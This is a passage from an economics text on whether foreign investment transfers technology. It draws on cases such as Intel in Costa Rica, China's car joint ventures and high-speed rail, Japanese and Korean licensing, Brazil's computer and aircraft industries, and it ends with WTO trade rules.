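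In April 2014 Intel announced that it was closing its assembly and testing plant in Costa Rica and moving the work to Asia. The plant had produced just over a fifth of the country's exports in the previous year, according to IndustryWeek, and 1,500 of Intel's 2,700 employees there lost their jobs. Intel kept its engineers, added 250 people at a new laboratory, and ended the year with 1,550 staff in the country. The news site Q Costa Rica reported that Intel also gave machinery to other companies and held job fairs for the people it had laid off. Some of the plant's knowledge probably spread that way, but it is unclear how much reached Costa Rican-owned firms.

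In December 2020 Intel announced that it would return to assembly in Costa Rica with a new 350-million-dollar operation, and it soon raised the investment to 600 million. By then it again employed more than 2,700 people, as many as in 2014 but in more specialised work, according to *Intel Costa Rica increases investment to $600 million*, from CINDE, the country's investment-promotion agency. Costa Rica's exports of transformation services, which means processing goods that belong to someone else, rose from an average of about 114 million dollars a year to 750 million a year in the two years after the reinvestment, as Naranjo reports in *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* (2025).

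In July 2025 Intel announced a second closure. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring* (2025) reports that Intel is moving assembly and testing to Malaysia and Vietnam, but says it will keep more than 2,000 people in Costa Rica in engineering and corporate jobs. Qorvo, another American chip company, was leaving altogether. An association of companies in the country's free-trade zones warned of the reverse of the signalling effect, in which the departures would worry other investors.

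Intel's record on the test for an enclave is mixed. The skilled jobs have lasted. About 1,000 engineering and office staff stayed after the first closure and about 2,000 after the second, and the research centre designs and tests circuits and software. But headquarters made the decisions about the factory. Intel explained both closures by the efficiency of its global network, so a local manager could probably have done little to prevent them.

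Vietnam now faces the same questions. Intel's plant there is the company's largest assembly and testing site, and is taking over a data-centre chip production line from Costa Rica, as Thuong and Nguyen report in *Intel shifts data center chip production line to Vietnam* (2026). Intel has also given the plant an advanced method of joining several chips in one package. This will make the plant more capable, but Vietnamese firms will gain only if they supply the plant, hire its engineers or learn from it in some other way.

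### Does a country need a minimum level of skill?

Local firms may also fail to learn because they lack absorptive capacity. The best-known evidence comes from Borensztein, De Gregorio and Lee (1998), who studied investment from industrialised countries in 69 developing countries during the 1970s and 1980s. They found that this investment contributed to growth only where the population had reached a minimum level of schooling.

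To find such a threshold, economists let the effect of foreign investment vary with schooling:

effect on growth = a + b × H

Here H is the average years of schooling, a is the effect of investment in a country with no schooling, and b is how much each extra year changes that effect. If a is negative and b is positive, investment starts to help when H passes −a/b. With invented values of −0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, the threshold is two years, but if the true value of b is 0.2, it is three. Both a and b are uncertain estimates, so a modest error in either can move many countries across the threshold.

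A more basic objection, which Aitken and Harrison also raised about industries, is that investors may choose countries that are already growing fast. Carkovic and Levine (2002) used a different sample, covering 72 countries from 1960 to 1995, and a different method, which tried to isolate the part of foreign investment that growth and countries' lasting characteristics did not explain. Alfaro and Rodríguez-Clare report that this part had no robust positive effect on growth. The schooling threshold rests on an earlier method that dealt less fully with these problems, so it is not a safe guide to which countries should seek investment.

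The general idea has better support than any particular number. A study of Uruguayan factories in 1988 found spillovers only to local plants that were moderately behind the foreign ones. It covered a single year, so it could not rule out that foreign firms had chosen stronger industries. But its result agrees with the much larger collection of studies described earlier, which found that suppliers gain more when the foreign firm's technological lead is slight. Alfaro and other economists found that foreign investment did more for growth in countries with developed financial markets. That fits Guadalajara, where local firms knew how to make computers but couldn't borrow enough to expand.

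Guadalajara also shows that skill is not enough. Its firms had decades of experience in electronics, but the foreign companies still bought nearly everything abroad. Paus and Gallagher argue that a country must be able to supply multinationals at a time when the multinationals want to buy there. Training engineers can give a country that ability, but whether the multinationals want to buy there depends largely on their global strategies.

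### What happens when the owner leaves

Productivity gains from a foreign takeover can reverse when the owner sells, and the clearest evidence comes from Indonesia. Arnold and Javorcik (2009) compared factories that foreign investors had bought with similar factories that stayed in Indonesian hands, and found that the acquired ones were 13.5 per cent more productive after three years. Foreign buyers tend to pick good factories, as Aitken and Harrison found in Venezuela, but this probably does not explain the whole gain, because the comparison was with similar factories.

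Javorcik and Poelhekke (2017) looked at Indonesian factories that foreign owners had sold to local ones. Productivity, output and the share of production exported all fell. If the factories had fully absorbed what their foreign owners knew, they should have kept most of the gains from foreign ownership, since the buildings, the machines and presumably many of the workers stayed. They probably lost the parent's continuing supply of management, designs and foreign customers. Owners may also sell factories whose prospects are getting worse, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

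Independent suppliers may be better able to keep their gains, because they run their own businesses and can look for new customers. The Costa Rican study offers less evidence about what suppliers keep after multinationals leave, because most of the suppliers it covers could still sell to a multinational.

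## Did China's joint-venture requirements transfer technology?

The foreign electronics plants in Guadalajara could import nearly all their parts, and local firms learned little from them. China tried to force a different result in its car industry. For about four decades, until 2022, foreign carmakers could generally produce cars there only through a company co-owned with a Chinese firm. Economists call this arrangement quid pro quo, because the foreign firm shares its technology in return for market access. The Chinese partners did learn from it, but slowly, and it explains only a small part of their progress. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, estimate that it accounted for 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the partners' own cars between 2001 and 2014.

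### From imported kits to the policy of 1994

In 1978 China produced about 2,600 passenger vehicles. That October General Motors sent a delegation to China, and the company's chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested a joint venture. According to Bai and colleagues, the idea was new to his hosts, but they took it to the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, who approved it. GM's board then vetoed the investment. American Motors formed China's first car joint venture, with a Beijing firm, in 1983, and Volkswagen formed the second in Shanghai a year later.

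These early ventures taught their Chinese partners very little. China charged an import tariff of 180 or 220 per cent on a finished car, depending on engine size, and less on parts. Foreign firms therefore sent "knockdown kits" containing every component of a car, often an outdated model, for the ventures' workers to assemble. Assembling imported parts such as gearboxes didn't teach the workers how to make them. The foreign firms also faced few competitors in China, so they could keep selling old designs.

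In 1994 the government issued its first industrial policy for cars, which banned kit assembly and rewarded ventures for using Chinese parts. In effect, it tried to create by law the backward linkages that Guadalajara's plants lacked. The policy also required ventures to set up research centres to develop products and train local staff, and it capped foreign ownership at 50 per cent.

The 50 per cent cap on foreign ownership was a compromise. An equal share gave the Chinese side a say in what the venture made and where it bought its parts. A lower cap would have increased that say but cut the foreign firm's profit and its incentive to bring good technology. Foreign firms owned between 30 and 50 per cent of the first four car ventures, and after 1994 they almost always owned half.

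The Chinese partners, all state-owned companies, were a weak point in this plan. Bai and colleagues describe them as more concerned with production and sales targets than with their own technical abilities. They could meet those targets by selling Volkswagens. A witness quoted in *China's 13th Five-Year Plan*, a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, called it a "fatal flaw" that the government never required the ventures to sell cars under new Chinese brand names. The government didn't make Chinese brands an explicit goal until 2004. Volkswagen's Shanghai partner, by then called SAIC, launched its own brand in 2006, 22 years after the venture began.

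When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it accepted rules that bar governments from demanding technology in return for market access. It dropped the joint-venture requirement in many industries but kept it for cars, where a cap on foreign ownership could still lead companies to share technology without explicitly requiring it. Some companies also felt informal pressure. In a 2018 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, cited by Bai and colleagues, 21 per cent of 434 companies reported pressure to transfer technology, as did 44 per cent of those in aerospace. China used similar terms in shipbuilding and high-speed rail, and foreign cloud-computing companies still operate there through Chinese partners.

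### How to tell whether a partner learned

J.D. Power, a market-research company, surveys recent car buyers. In China it put more than 200 questions to about 110 owners of each model, and the models it covered made up over 90 per cent of sales. The table shows the average number of faults per 100 cars in the first 90 days.

| Maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Their Chinese partners, under their own brands | 485 | 123 |
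| Other Chinese carmakers | 348 | 133 |

The partners started with the worst cars and ended slightly ahead of the other Chinese carmakers, but this doesn't prove that the ventures helped them. The partners were all state-owned, while many of the other firms were private, so the two groups may have differed in money, staff or political support. Bai and colleagues also couldn't compare each partner before and after its venture, because the partners had made practically no passenger cars before.

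Researchers looked at what each foreign partner was good at. German carmakers tend to make strong engines, for example, and Japanese ones fuel-efficient cars. BMW's Chinese partner was Brilliance, and one of Toyota's was FAW. If Brilliance had learned from BMW, its own cars should have had better engines than their general quality would suggest, and FAW's cars should likewise have shared Toyota's strengths. Some 2014 models fitted this pattern. The joint venture's BMW 5 Series did better on engines, the Toyota RAV4 did better on interiors, and Brilliance's and FAW's own models differed from each other in the same way.

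The comparison has to separate being good at engines from being good in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brilliance's car has 22 engine faults and 12 interior faults per 100 cars, and FAW's has 18 and 4. FAW's car is better in both categories. But Brilliance's car has on average 6 more faults per category, so we would expect it to have 24 engine faults. It has only 22, so Brilliance is relatively good at engines compared with FAW.

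Bai and colleagues calculated relative strengths like this for 19 aspects of quality. They then paired every Chinese model with every joint-venture model on sale in the same year, which gave nearly 14,000 pairs, of which 723 linked a venture to its own partner. In simplified form, they estimated

Cₖ = α + (β + γ × P) × Vₖ

Cₖ is the Chinese model's relative strength in aspect k, such as engines, and Vₖ is the venture model's. P is 1 if the Chinese firm is the venture's partner and 0 otherwise. γ measures how much more a partner's car resembles the venture's car than another Chinese firm's car does.

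When a venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect, its partner's models of the same type, such as large saloons, scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than those of other Chinese firms (γ = 0.098). For two models from the same venture, the figure was 0.584, so the partners had picked up about 17 per cent (0.098 divided by 0.584) of the resemblance found within a single company. That share was 28 per cent for ventures formed before 2000, and there was no effect for later ones. The resemblance between partners' and ventures' models appeared only after a venture had existed for more than ten years.

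Some of this resemblance could exist because foreign firms chose partners with strengths like their own, but the Chinese firms had no strengths in cars when the older ventures began. The choice of partner could also be nearly accidental. In 1978 a Chinese minister went to Germany to court Daimler-Benz, noticed how many Volkswagens were on the streets, and visited Volkswagen as well.

Brilliance might also have invested in engines because buyers associated it with BMW, but better-known partnerships didn't produce more similar cars. In surveys, 74 per cent of consumers knew of the BMW partnership, while only 7 per cent knew that the French group PSA was a partner of the Chinese carmaker Changan. The partners didn't simply buy the technology either. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry, only 27 came from a joint venture.

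The economists found two likely channels for this learning, staff moves and shared suppliers. In nearly 53,000 LinkedIn profiles, they identified 617 people who had moved from a joint venture to a Chinese carmaker. About 27 per cent of them went to the venture's own partner, three times the share that chance would predict. These extra moves could account for 34 per cent of what the partners learned. A partner's model and a venture's model also had 12 suppliers in common on average, compared with 5.4 for models from unrelated firms, which could account for another 14 per cent. Both estimates rest on correlations, and firms that were already learning from each other may have exchanged more staff.

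Bai and colleagues conclude that learning would largely continue without the requirement, because people can change jobs and suppliers can serve several customers without joint ownership. That is probably right for suppliers but less certain for staff, because the 34 per cent comes from extra moves between firms that had an ownership tie, and some of those moves might stop without one.

### What 8.3 per cent leaves out

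In 2001 the partners' own cars had 498 faults per 100 cars, and by 2014 they had 375 fewer. The ventures' cars had 179 on average over the whole period. Bai and colleagues assume that each partner closed 9.8 per cent of its original gap with the ventures by learning from them:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 faults, and 31 ÷ 375 ≈ 8.3 per cent

The calculation applies an estimate based on relative strengths, such as engines compared with interiors, to the general level of quality. A partner might have learned more or less about general quality control than about engines, and the method can't be used to tell which.

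The 8.3 per cent estimate also leaves out gains shared by all Chinese carmakers. If Volkswagen's arrival in Shanghai improved every parts maker in the city, and all Chinese carmakers then got better parts, the joint-venture partners would have no advantage over the others and the estimate would show no gain. The total benefit of foreign investment in cars could therefore be much larger. But that would not show that the joint-venture requirement helped, because foreign firms might have brought better technology, or different models, if they had been free to own their factories. Bai and colleagues take the models the ventures produced as given, so they can't say how the industry would have developed without the policy.

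There is some evidence that knowledge from the ventures spread widely. Nearly three-quarters of the people who left a venture for a Chinese carmaker went to a firm that was not its partner. Firms without a partner also eventually did best. According to Pekingnology's *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, joint ventures with state-owned companies dominated the industry until the mid-2010s, and private Chinese firms then overtook the state-owned ones as electric cars took off. Geely, a private company that had no foreign joint-venture partner in the period Bai and colleagues studied, now offers Western carmakers "reverse joint ventures", in which they would use its technology and staff to develop cars faster (The Drive, 2026).

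Howell (2018) judged the policy more harshly in a study of the same industry subtitled *A Chinese Industrial Policy That Backfired*. The study examined how carmakers responded when China tightened its fuel-economy standards. This is a good test of what a carmaker has learned, because a firm with better engine technology can meet the standard without making its cars lighter or less powerful. Howell found that Chinese firms with foreign partners coped worst, although they should have coped best if the partnerships had transferred technology.

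Howell's result and that of Bai and colleagues can both be right. A partner can learn to build cars with fewer faults by watching how the venture builds them and still be unable to redesign an engine when the rules change. Selling foreign cars may also have given the partners an easy income and little reason to develop their own. State ownership may matter too, but because every partner was state-owned, its effect is hard to separate from that of the ventures.

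### Joint ventures outside the car industry

Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2018), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer*, studied joint ventures across Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors had chosen partners that were larger, more productive and more inventive than other Chinese firms, so simply comparing the two groups would have exaggerated the benefit. The economists instead compared how each partner changed after its venture began with how firms that never had one changed over the same years. Productivity had followed similar trends in both groups before the ventures. Afterwards, the partners' productivity rose by about 7 per cent more, and their patent applications by between 5 and 6 per cent more. The estimated productivity gain was 15 per cent under a method that allows the effect to differ between firms.

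Partners gained more if they were young, small and privately owned. State-owned partners gained much less, if anything, which may help explain why the car partners took more than ten years to learn.

Some of these ventures brought in technology that a Chinese firm could hardly have bought. In 2003 the telecoms company Huawei formed one with 3Com, an American maker of network equipment. 3Com let the venture use its licence for internet technology. Huawei formed another in 2007 with Symantec, then the world's largest developer of security software. It ended in 2012, largely because Symantec worried that the link would hurt its standing with the US government.

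Jiang and colleagues also found gains at firms that had no part in a venture. Chinese firms were more productive when ventures made up more of their industry's sales, and after 2001 firms that sold to industries with many ventures gained too. The effect within industries accounted for about 5 per cent of the growth in average productivity over the period. That effect is hard to reconcile with the finding of Lu, Tao and Zhu, described earlier, that foreign investment reduced the productivity of Chinese firms in the same industry. Chinese firms may learn more from joint ventures than from other foreign competitors, or lose fewer customers to them. But the method of Lu and colleagues guards better against crediting foreign investment with productivity that an industry owes to other strengths.

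It is unclear whether joint ventures spread more knowledge than wholly foreign-owned factories, because the estimates have changed between versions of the research. In 2018 Jiang and colleagues estimated that spillovers from joint ventures were perhaps twice as large. In *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology*, a 2019 summary, the same economists called the two "approximately equal". Another revision again found larger spillovers from joint ventures, and the main text of the 2023 version omits the comparison.

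Spillovers from joint ventures grew after 2001, just as China was dropping the joint-venture requirement in many industries. Equity joint ventures fell from 43 per cent of foreign investment in 1997 to 19 per cent in 2012, while wholly foreign-owned firms rose from 36 to 77 per cent. Jiang and colleagues think that joining the World Trade Organization made China's policy more predictable and strengthened its protection of intellectual property, so foreign firms were willing to bring better technology. China's technical capability was also growing in these years, which would have helped its firms learn from that technology.

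### What a foreign firm holds back

The main argument against joint-venture requirements, which Moran made about Venezuela, is that a firm forced to share its technology will bring less of it. Javorcik and Spatareanu explain why in *To Share or Not To Share*. A local partner can apply what it learns from the venture to its other businesses, and if it does the hiring, it has little reason to stop trained staff from leaving. Unilever's partner in China, for example, began making a detergent with a formula and box similar to those of Omo, the venture's own brand. Earlier studies they cite found that multinationals put more resources into transferring technology to subsidiaries they owned outright, and transferred it faster.

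Jointly owned firms tend to buy more locally, as they did in Latvia, probably in part because they make less advanced products, whose parts local suppliers are more likely to be able to make. In Javorcik and Spatareanu's study of Romania between 1998 and 2003, a one-standard-deviation rise in the presence of jointly owned firms was associated with a 4.4 per cent rise in the productivity of domestic firms in the industries that supplied them. Wholly foreign-owned firms had no such effect. Both kinds harmed domestic firms in their own industry, but the jointly owned ones tended to harm them less.

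How much local firms learn depends on how much technology the foreign firm brings and what share of it reaches them. Suppose a wholly owned factory brings technology worth 100 and a tenth of it reaches local firms, so they gain 10. If a joint venture brings technology worth 60 and a quarter of it reaches them, they gain 15. But if the foreign firm is so worried about leaks that it brings only 30, they gain 7.5, less than from the wholly owned factory. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured both quantities well enough to say whether China's carmakers learned more from joint ventures than they would have from wholly owned factories.

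Some technology seems not to have reached China. Gallagher's *Foreign Technology in China's Automobile Industry* found in the early 2000s that cars made in China had considerably less advanced emissions controls and fuel-efficiency technology than those in Europe, Japan and the United States. The joint-venture requirement could have caused this gap, but so could weak competition or undemanding standards.

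The Romanian result applies only partly to China, because Romania did not limit foreign ownership. Investors with valuable secrets could avoid taking a partner, so those who shared ownership probably had less to protect. A joint-venture requirement also applies to firms that would rather invest alone, and some of them will hold back their best technology while others will stay away.

China could require joint ventures even if the rule drove a few foreign firms away. Rhodium Group, a research firm, calls the Chinese market a "cash cow" for most foreign carmakers until 2022, despite the mandatory ventures and high tariffs. A country with a small market would have much less to offer in return for technology. Even China relaxed the rule for a company it particularly wanted. It let the American electric-car maker Tesla own its Shanghai factory outright, although Jiang and colleagues note that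 the agreement still involved cooperation with local authorities on research and technology.

### Who paid?

Foreign firms agreed to these terms because they expected to profit, but a deal can profit a firm and still harm its home country.

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, estimated the cost with a model of the world economy built around technology capital, which is know-how that a firm can use in several places at once. A carmaker that has designed an engine can build it in Ohio and in Shanghai without paying for the design twice. Under quid pro quo, it gives up part of its rights to the design to use it in Shanghai. Holmes and colleagues estimated that the policy raised consumption in China by nearly 5 per cent and lowered it in the advanced economies by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. Because the advanced economies consumed far more than China, their combined loss in money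 could have been nearly as large as China's gain.

Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, argues that the joint-venture policy imposes short-term costs on the firms that hand over technology. In the long term, he argues, it reduces investment in technology worldwide, since firms have less reason to develop technology they will have to share. The model also helps to explain why so little investment flowed between China and the rich countries, according to a 2013 digest from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where the economists behind the model worked.

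Choi and colleagues asked who gained and lost within the United States. They found that in industries with more foreign investment in China, American firms later did worse in sales, employment, investment and innovation. In their model, each industry has one large and one smaller firm in each country. The large American firm can form a venture with the large Chinese one and is in effect paid for its technology, but it ignores the smaller American firm's later losses.

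Two invented ventures show how this can go wrong. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Venture A | Venture B |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's gain from the venture | 100 | 100 |
| Large firm's later loss to Chinese competitors | −30 | −30 |
| Other American firms' later losses | −90 | −40 |
| Result for the large firm | 70 | 70 |
| Result for all American firms | −20 | 30 |

The large firm signs both deals because it makes $70 million from each. If it had to compensate the other American firms for their losses, it would sign only B. When Choi and colleagues simulated such a rule, far fewer ventures formed. Those that did benefited the United States overall, so adding a ban made the country worse off. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from firms not having to pay for the losses they cause, and that a complete ban is a crude remedy.

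Without such a rule, a ban from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2 per cent, measured as a permanent increase in consumption. The large firms' profits would have fallen by 22 per cent and the smaller firms' would have risen by 4.9 per cent, leaving total American profits lower. The country still gains in the model because the large firms keep more production at home, which raises real wages by 2.9 per cent. China's welfare would have been 10.3 per cent lower. That is about twice the gain that Holmes and colleagues attribute to quid pro quo, but Choi and colleagues removed the American ventures altogether, not just the condition attached to them.

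The United States would probably have gained less than the estimated 1.2 per cent by acting alone. The model contains only two countries, so a ban leaves China with no other foreign partners. In reality, German and Japanese carmakers would still have been there. GM's board turned China down in 1978, but Volkswagen went ahead, and GM entered in 1997 through a venture with Volkswagen's Shanghai partner.

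The result also depends on when a ban starts. Choi and Shin report that a ban starting in 2025 would reduce American welfare by 0.7 per cent. Chinese firms have caught up so far that they have less to learn from American ones, while the American firms would still lose the profits. They find that restrictions work best in industries where the technological gap is large. The strategic worry that Alfaro and colleagues describe, however, grows as the recipient nears the frontier. A government concerned with power may therefore want to restrict ventures just when the economic case for doing so has gone. American restrictions came late by the economic measure. The CHIPS and Science Act, which bars recipients of its subsidies from making certain investments in China, dates from 2022.

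## How did other countries and industries obtain foreign technology?

China's government insisted on shared ownership in the car industry but paid much less attention to what the Chinese side learned. Japan and South Korea instead kept most foreign owners out and licensed foreign technology. China's railway ministry made foreign companies compete for its orders and refused to pay if the Chinese side had not learned enough. Brazil reserved part of its computer market for local firms, whose machines were expensive and never caught up with foreign ones.

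### Licensing in Japan

After the Second World War, Japan was short of dollars, and laws passed in 1949 and 1950 let the government ration them. A company that wanted to pay royalties abroad needed official approval, in practice from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). The ministry discouraged foreign ownership and used its control over payments to bargain on behalf of Japanese industry as a whole.

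A single negotiator can get a lower price than competing buyers. Suppose a furnace design is worth 10 million dollars to each of three steelmakers, and teaching each one to use it costs the owner 1 million. If the three bid against each other for an exclusive licence, the price will approach 10 million. If one negotiator buys for all three and can threaten to choose a rival design, the total price can fall towards 3 million. MITI did something similar in 1956 with an Austrian process for making steel with oxygen. Nippon Kokan took out the licence and shared it with other Japanese producers, who paid far less per tonne than American ones.

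Japan found computer technology harder to obtain because IBM's patents covered so much of the field. According to Chalmers Johnson's history *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), an official at the trade ministry, MITI, threatened to obstruct IBM's business in Japan unless it licensed its patents to Japanese companies for a royalty of no more than 5 per cent. IBM agreed in 1960, and MITI let it manufacture in Japan. The licences allowed Japanese firms to build computers, but much of the know-how came from IBM's American competitors, including RCA and Honeywell, which signed agreements with individual Japanese makers. By 1979 Fujitsu was selling more computers in Japan than IBM.

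Abegglen and Stalk's *Kaisha* (1985) counts about 42,000 contracts to import technology into Japan between 1951 and 1984, at a total cost of about 17 billion dollars. That is roughly 400,000 dollars per contract, a low price for the technology Japan got.

It is less clear how much credit the ministry deserves. MITI at first delayed approval of the $25,000 that the small company later called Sony needed for a transistor licence, because officials doubted it could use the technology. The economists Richard Beason and David Weinstein found that Japan gave more support to slow-growing industries than to fast-growing ones, and they found no sign that the support raised productivity. They studied subsidies, tariffs, loans and tax breaks, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from bargaining over licences. But Sony and its competitors would probably have used foreign technology well under most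 policies, and MITI's clearest contribution was to lower the price they paid for it.

### Licensing and support in South Korea

South Korea also preferred licensing to foreign ownership, but its firms started with much less. Korean adults averaged 3.2 years of schooling in 1960 and Japanese adults 7.2, according to Li and Lazonick (2022), in *China's Development Path*. The Korean government therefore did more to help the firms that adopted foreign technology. From 1973 it steered cheap loans to steel, shipbuilding, machinery and other heavy industries, and expected results in return, above all exports. Alice Amsden argues in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that this exchange set Korea apart from other countries that subsidised industry, because Korean firms that performed badly risked losing their support.

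Hyundai began making cars in 1968 by assembling Fords from kits, much as the early Chinese ventures assembled Volkswagens. When talks with Ford about a joint engine plant failed, Hyundai decided to produce its own car. Linsu Kim recounts in *Imitation to Innovation* (1997) that the company approached 26 companies in five countries for different parts of the work. An Italian studio styled the car, Mitsubishi licensed the engine, and a former British Leyland executive ran the project. Hyundai was selling the car, called the Pony, by 1976.

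Because Hyundai bought its technology in pieces, its engineers had to work out how the pieces fitted together, which a joint-venture partner would have done for them. Hyundai also could not get everything it needed this way. In the 1980s Mitsubishi would not share its newest engine, so Hyundai set out to design its own with help from a British consultancy. By Kim's account, the first prototype broke apart in testing, and the engineers scrapped eleven more before one survived. The engine went on sale in 1991, more than twenty years after the company assembled its first Ford.

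Hyundai is a famous success, so a fairer test of buying foreign technology would include lesser-known firms. The economists Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim compared Korean firms that had bought foreign technology with firms whose contracts fell through because the foreign seller pulled out. The buyers became more productive than the firms that lost their contracts, and firms near the buyers gained as well. This is good evidence that the technology mattered, because both groups had wanted it and found a seller. The programme was still costly. By 1980 Korea had far more heavy industry than it had orders for, and the government was pushing firms to merge.

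### China's high-speed trains

Before 2004 Chinese companies could not make trains that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. Chen and Tang, in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, explain how the Ministry of Railways changed this. In 2005 it abolished 41 local railway bureaus and took purchasing away from the regional ones, so that foreign companies faced a single buyer. Only joint ventures could supply the new network. The ministry also tested whether the Chinese partners had mastered the technology, and paid for the trains only if they had.

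Bombardier of Canada, Kawasaki of Japan, Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France took part, and competition among them weakened each company's bargaining position. In 2005, Chinese negotiators got Siemens to lower its price per train from 350 million to 250 million yuan and its technology transfer fee from 390 million to 80 million euros.

The engineers who received the technology were ready for it. Before the foreign companies arrived, the railway system had more than thirty engineering companies and four specialised research institutes, and it had designed its own fast train, the China Star. The ministry concentrated production in three state-owned manufacturers and made them compete. From 2008 it pushed them to design trains themselves, and in 2015 China introduced its own 350-kilometre-an-hour train. The high-speed fleet grew from 285 trains in 2009 to 3,241 in 2020. Kawasaki complained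 that trains China presented as its own were closely related to the Japanese design.

Chen and Tang conclude that rail did better than cars because a single powerful agency coordinated policy for rail but not for cars. That is plausible, but they compare only two industries, and no reorganisation could have changed the fact that trains have one buyer in China while cars have millions. The government could withhold payment from Siemens for a train, but it could hardly do the same to Volkswagen when private buyers were paying for the cars. Chen and Tang also judged the car industry a failure on the basis of petrol cars, and private Chinese companies have since done very well with electric ones.

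### Brazil's computers

Brazil wanted its own computer industry and had good engineers to build one. In the late 1970s the government began to reserve the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned firms, and a 1984 law extended the policy until 1992. IBM could keep making large computers in Brazil but not personal computers. The first Brazilian minicomputer makers licensed foreign technology, and the government expected them to design later models themselves.

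The policy produced dozens of firms and thousands of technical jobs. But Brazilian buyers typically paid about twice the international price or more for a personal computer, and many turned to smugglers. In a 1995 study, Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found that the price and performance of Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly but never caught up with the international frontier, which was also moving quickly. This gap raised costs for every other Brazilian industry that used computers.

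Brazil's government even kept foreign technology from Brazilian firms. In 1987 it refused to let them license Microsoft's operating system, arguing that a local product did the same job. The United States threatened tariffs on Brazilian exports, and Brazil partly gave way. When Brazil stopped reserving its computer market for local firms in 1992, most of the local manufacturers closed or became partners of foreign companies. The lasting gains were trained people and the good systems that Brazilian firms had built for local banks.

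Brazil did better with aircraft in the same years. In 1974 it offered American makers of light planes a choice between sharing production with Embraer, a new state-owned company, and facing high tariffs. Cessna, the market leader, refused, and its smaller competitor Piper accepted. Embraer drew its engineers from an aeronautical institute that the air force had built up since around 1950, learned mass production from Piper, and sold a plane of its own design to American regional airlines. Unlike Brazil's computer makers, it had to satisfy foreign customers.

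### What separates the cases

Four conditions recur in these cases: a market large enough to provide bargaining power, rival foreign suppliers, recipients who could use the technology, and pressure on those recipients to compete.

| Case | Market | Rival suppliers | Recipients | Pressure to compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers in Japan | Large | Several for know-how, but only IBM for its patents | Strong | Several local makers, and IBM |
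| Cars in South Korea | Small | Many | Weak at first | Export targets |
| High-speed trains in China | Very large, with one buyer | Four | Strong | Three local makers competing for orders |
| Cars in China | Very large | Several | Weak at first | Weak, since partners profited from foreign brands |
| Computers in Brazil | Fairly large | Many, mostly shut out | Fairly strong | Local competitors only |
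| Aircraft in Brazil | Fairly large | Three | Strong | Export customers |

None of the four is enough by itself, and a country can sometimes manage without one of them. South Korea had a small market, yet Hyundai obtained the technology it needed by paying for mature designs and methods that several companies were willing to sell. A large market matters more when a government wants something that firms would rather keep, as Japan did with IBM's patents. The IBM case is also the exception on rival suppliers, since no other company could supply those patents. IBM shared them because it badly wanted to manufacture in Japan.

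Competition among foreign suppliers brings a country little technology if its government bargains for something else. When foreign carmakers competed to enter China, the government used their rivalry to get half the ownership of each venture. China's railway ministry used competition among its foreign suppliers to get technology, and checked that the technology had arrived.

Average schooling, the usual measure of a country's capability, predicts these results badly. In Li and Lazonick's figures, Korean adults had less schooling in 1960 than adults in the Philippines (3.7 years) or Chile (5.0). In 1980 China's average of 3.7 years was well below the Philippines' 6.1 and Costa Rica's 5.4. Brazil's was only 2.6, yet Embraer still succeeded. The successful recipients all had a group of engineers in the right field, such as those at China's railway institutes. This narrower kind of absorptive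 capacity is cheaper to build than a better-educated population, though a country that wants to catch up in many industries will need both.

South Korea's state-owned steelmaker, POSCO, was an exception to the need for competition, becoming one of the world's most efficient producers without a comparable domestic rival. The pressure to perform came from Korean exporters, who needed cheap steel, and from the government, which judged the company by its results. Brazil's many computer makers, by contrast, competed hard with each other, but import restrictions protected them from better machines.

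Scholars chose most of these cases for their striking results, so the list is less reliable than a study of every attempt would be. It is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a proposed bargain.

### What trade law allows

Governments today have less freedom to make such bargains than Japan and South Korea had. A transfer requirement is a host-country rule that makes foreign companies share ownership, know-how or research, or buy locally, as a condition of entering the market. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO) has banned some of these requirements through its Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, which covers only trade in goods. For example, a government may not require a factory to buy local parts or limit the factory's imports to the value of its exports. In 1998 a WTO panel ruled against Indonesia for giving tax and tariff breaks to cars with enough Indonesian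 content.

The agreement doesn't mention ownership or know-how. It prohibits a rule that a carmaker must buy half its parts locally, but not a rule that it must give half its shares to a local partner. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it went further than the agreement required by promising not to demand technology in return for market access.

Even so, other countries found China's demands hard to challenge. Unlike the cap on foreign ownership, which was written law, the technology terms were in private contracts that both companies had signed. American trade officials reported in 2018 that much of the pressure was applied orally, and that companies feared retaliation if they gave evidence. When the United States brought a WTO case that year, it challenged the published Chinese rules that put foreign licensors at a disadvantage, which were easier to prove. China repealed the main ones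 in 2019, and the United States let the case lapse.

Another WTO agreement, on intellectual property (known as TRIPS), requires rich countries to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries, the United Nations' category for the poorest. The requirement, in Article 66.2, sets no amount and doesn't define technology transfer. Since 2003 rich countries have had to report each year on what they do. The researcher Suerie Moon examined nearly 300 programmes that they reported between 1999 and 2007 and found that fewer than a third were aimed specifically at the least-developed countries. Many were training courses or ordinary aid. There is little sign that the requirement has created new industries, which is unsurprising because the least-developed countries have small markets and can offer companies little in return.

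### Rebuilding a vaccine without its makers

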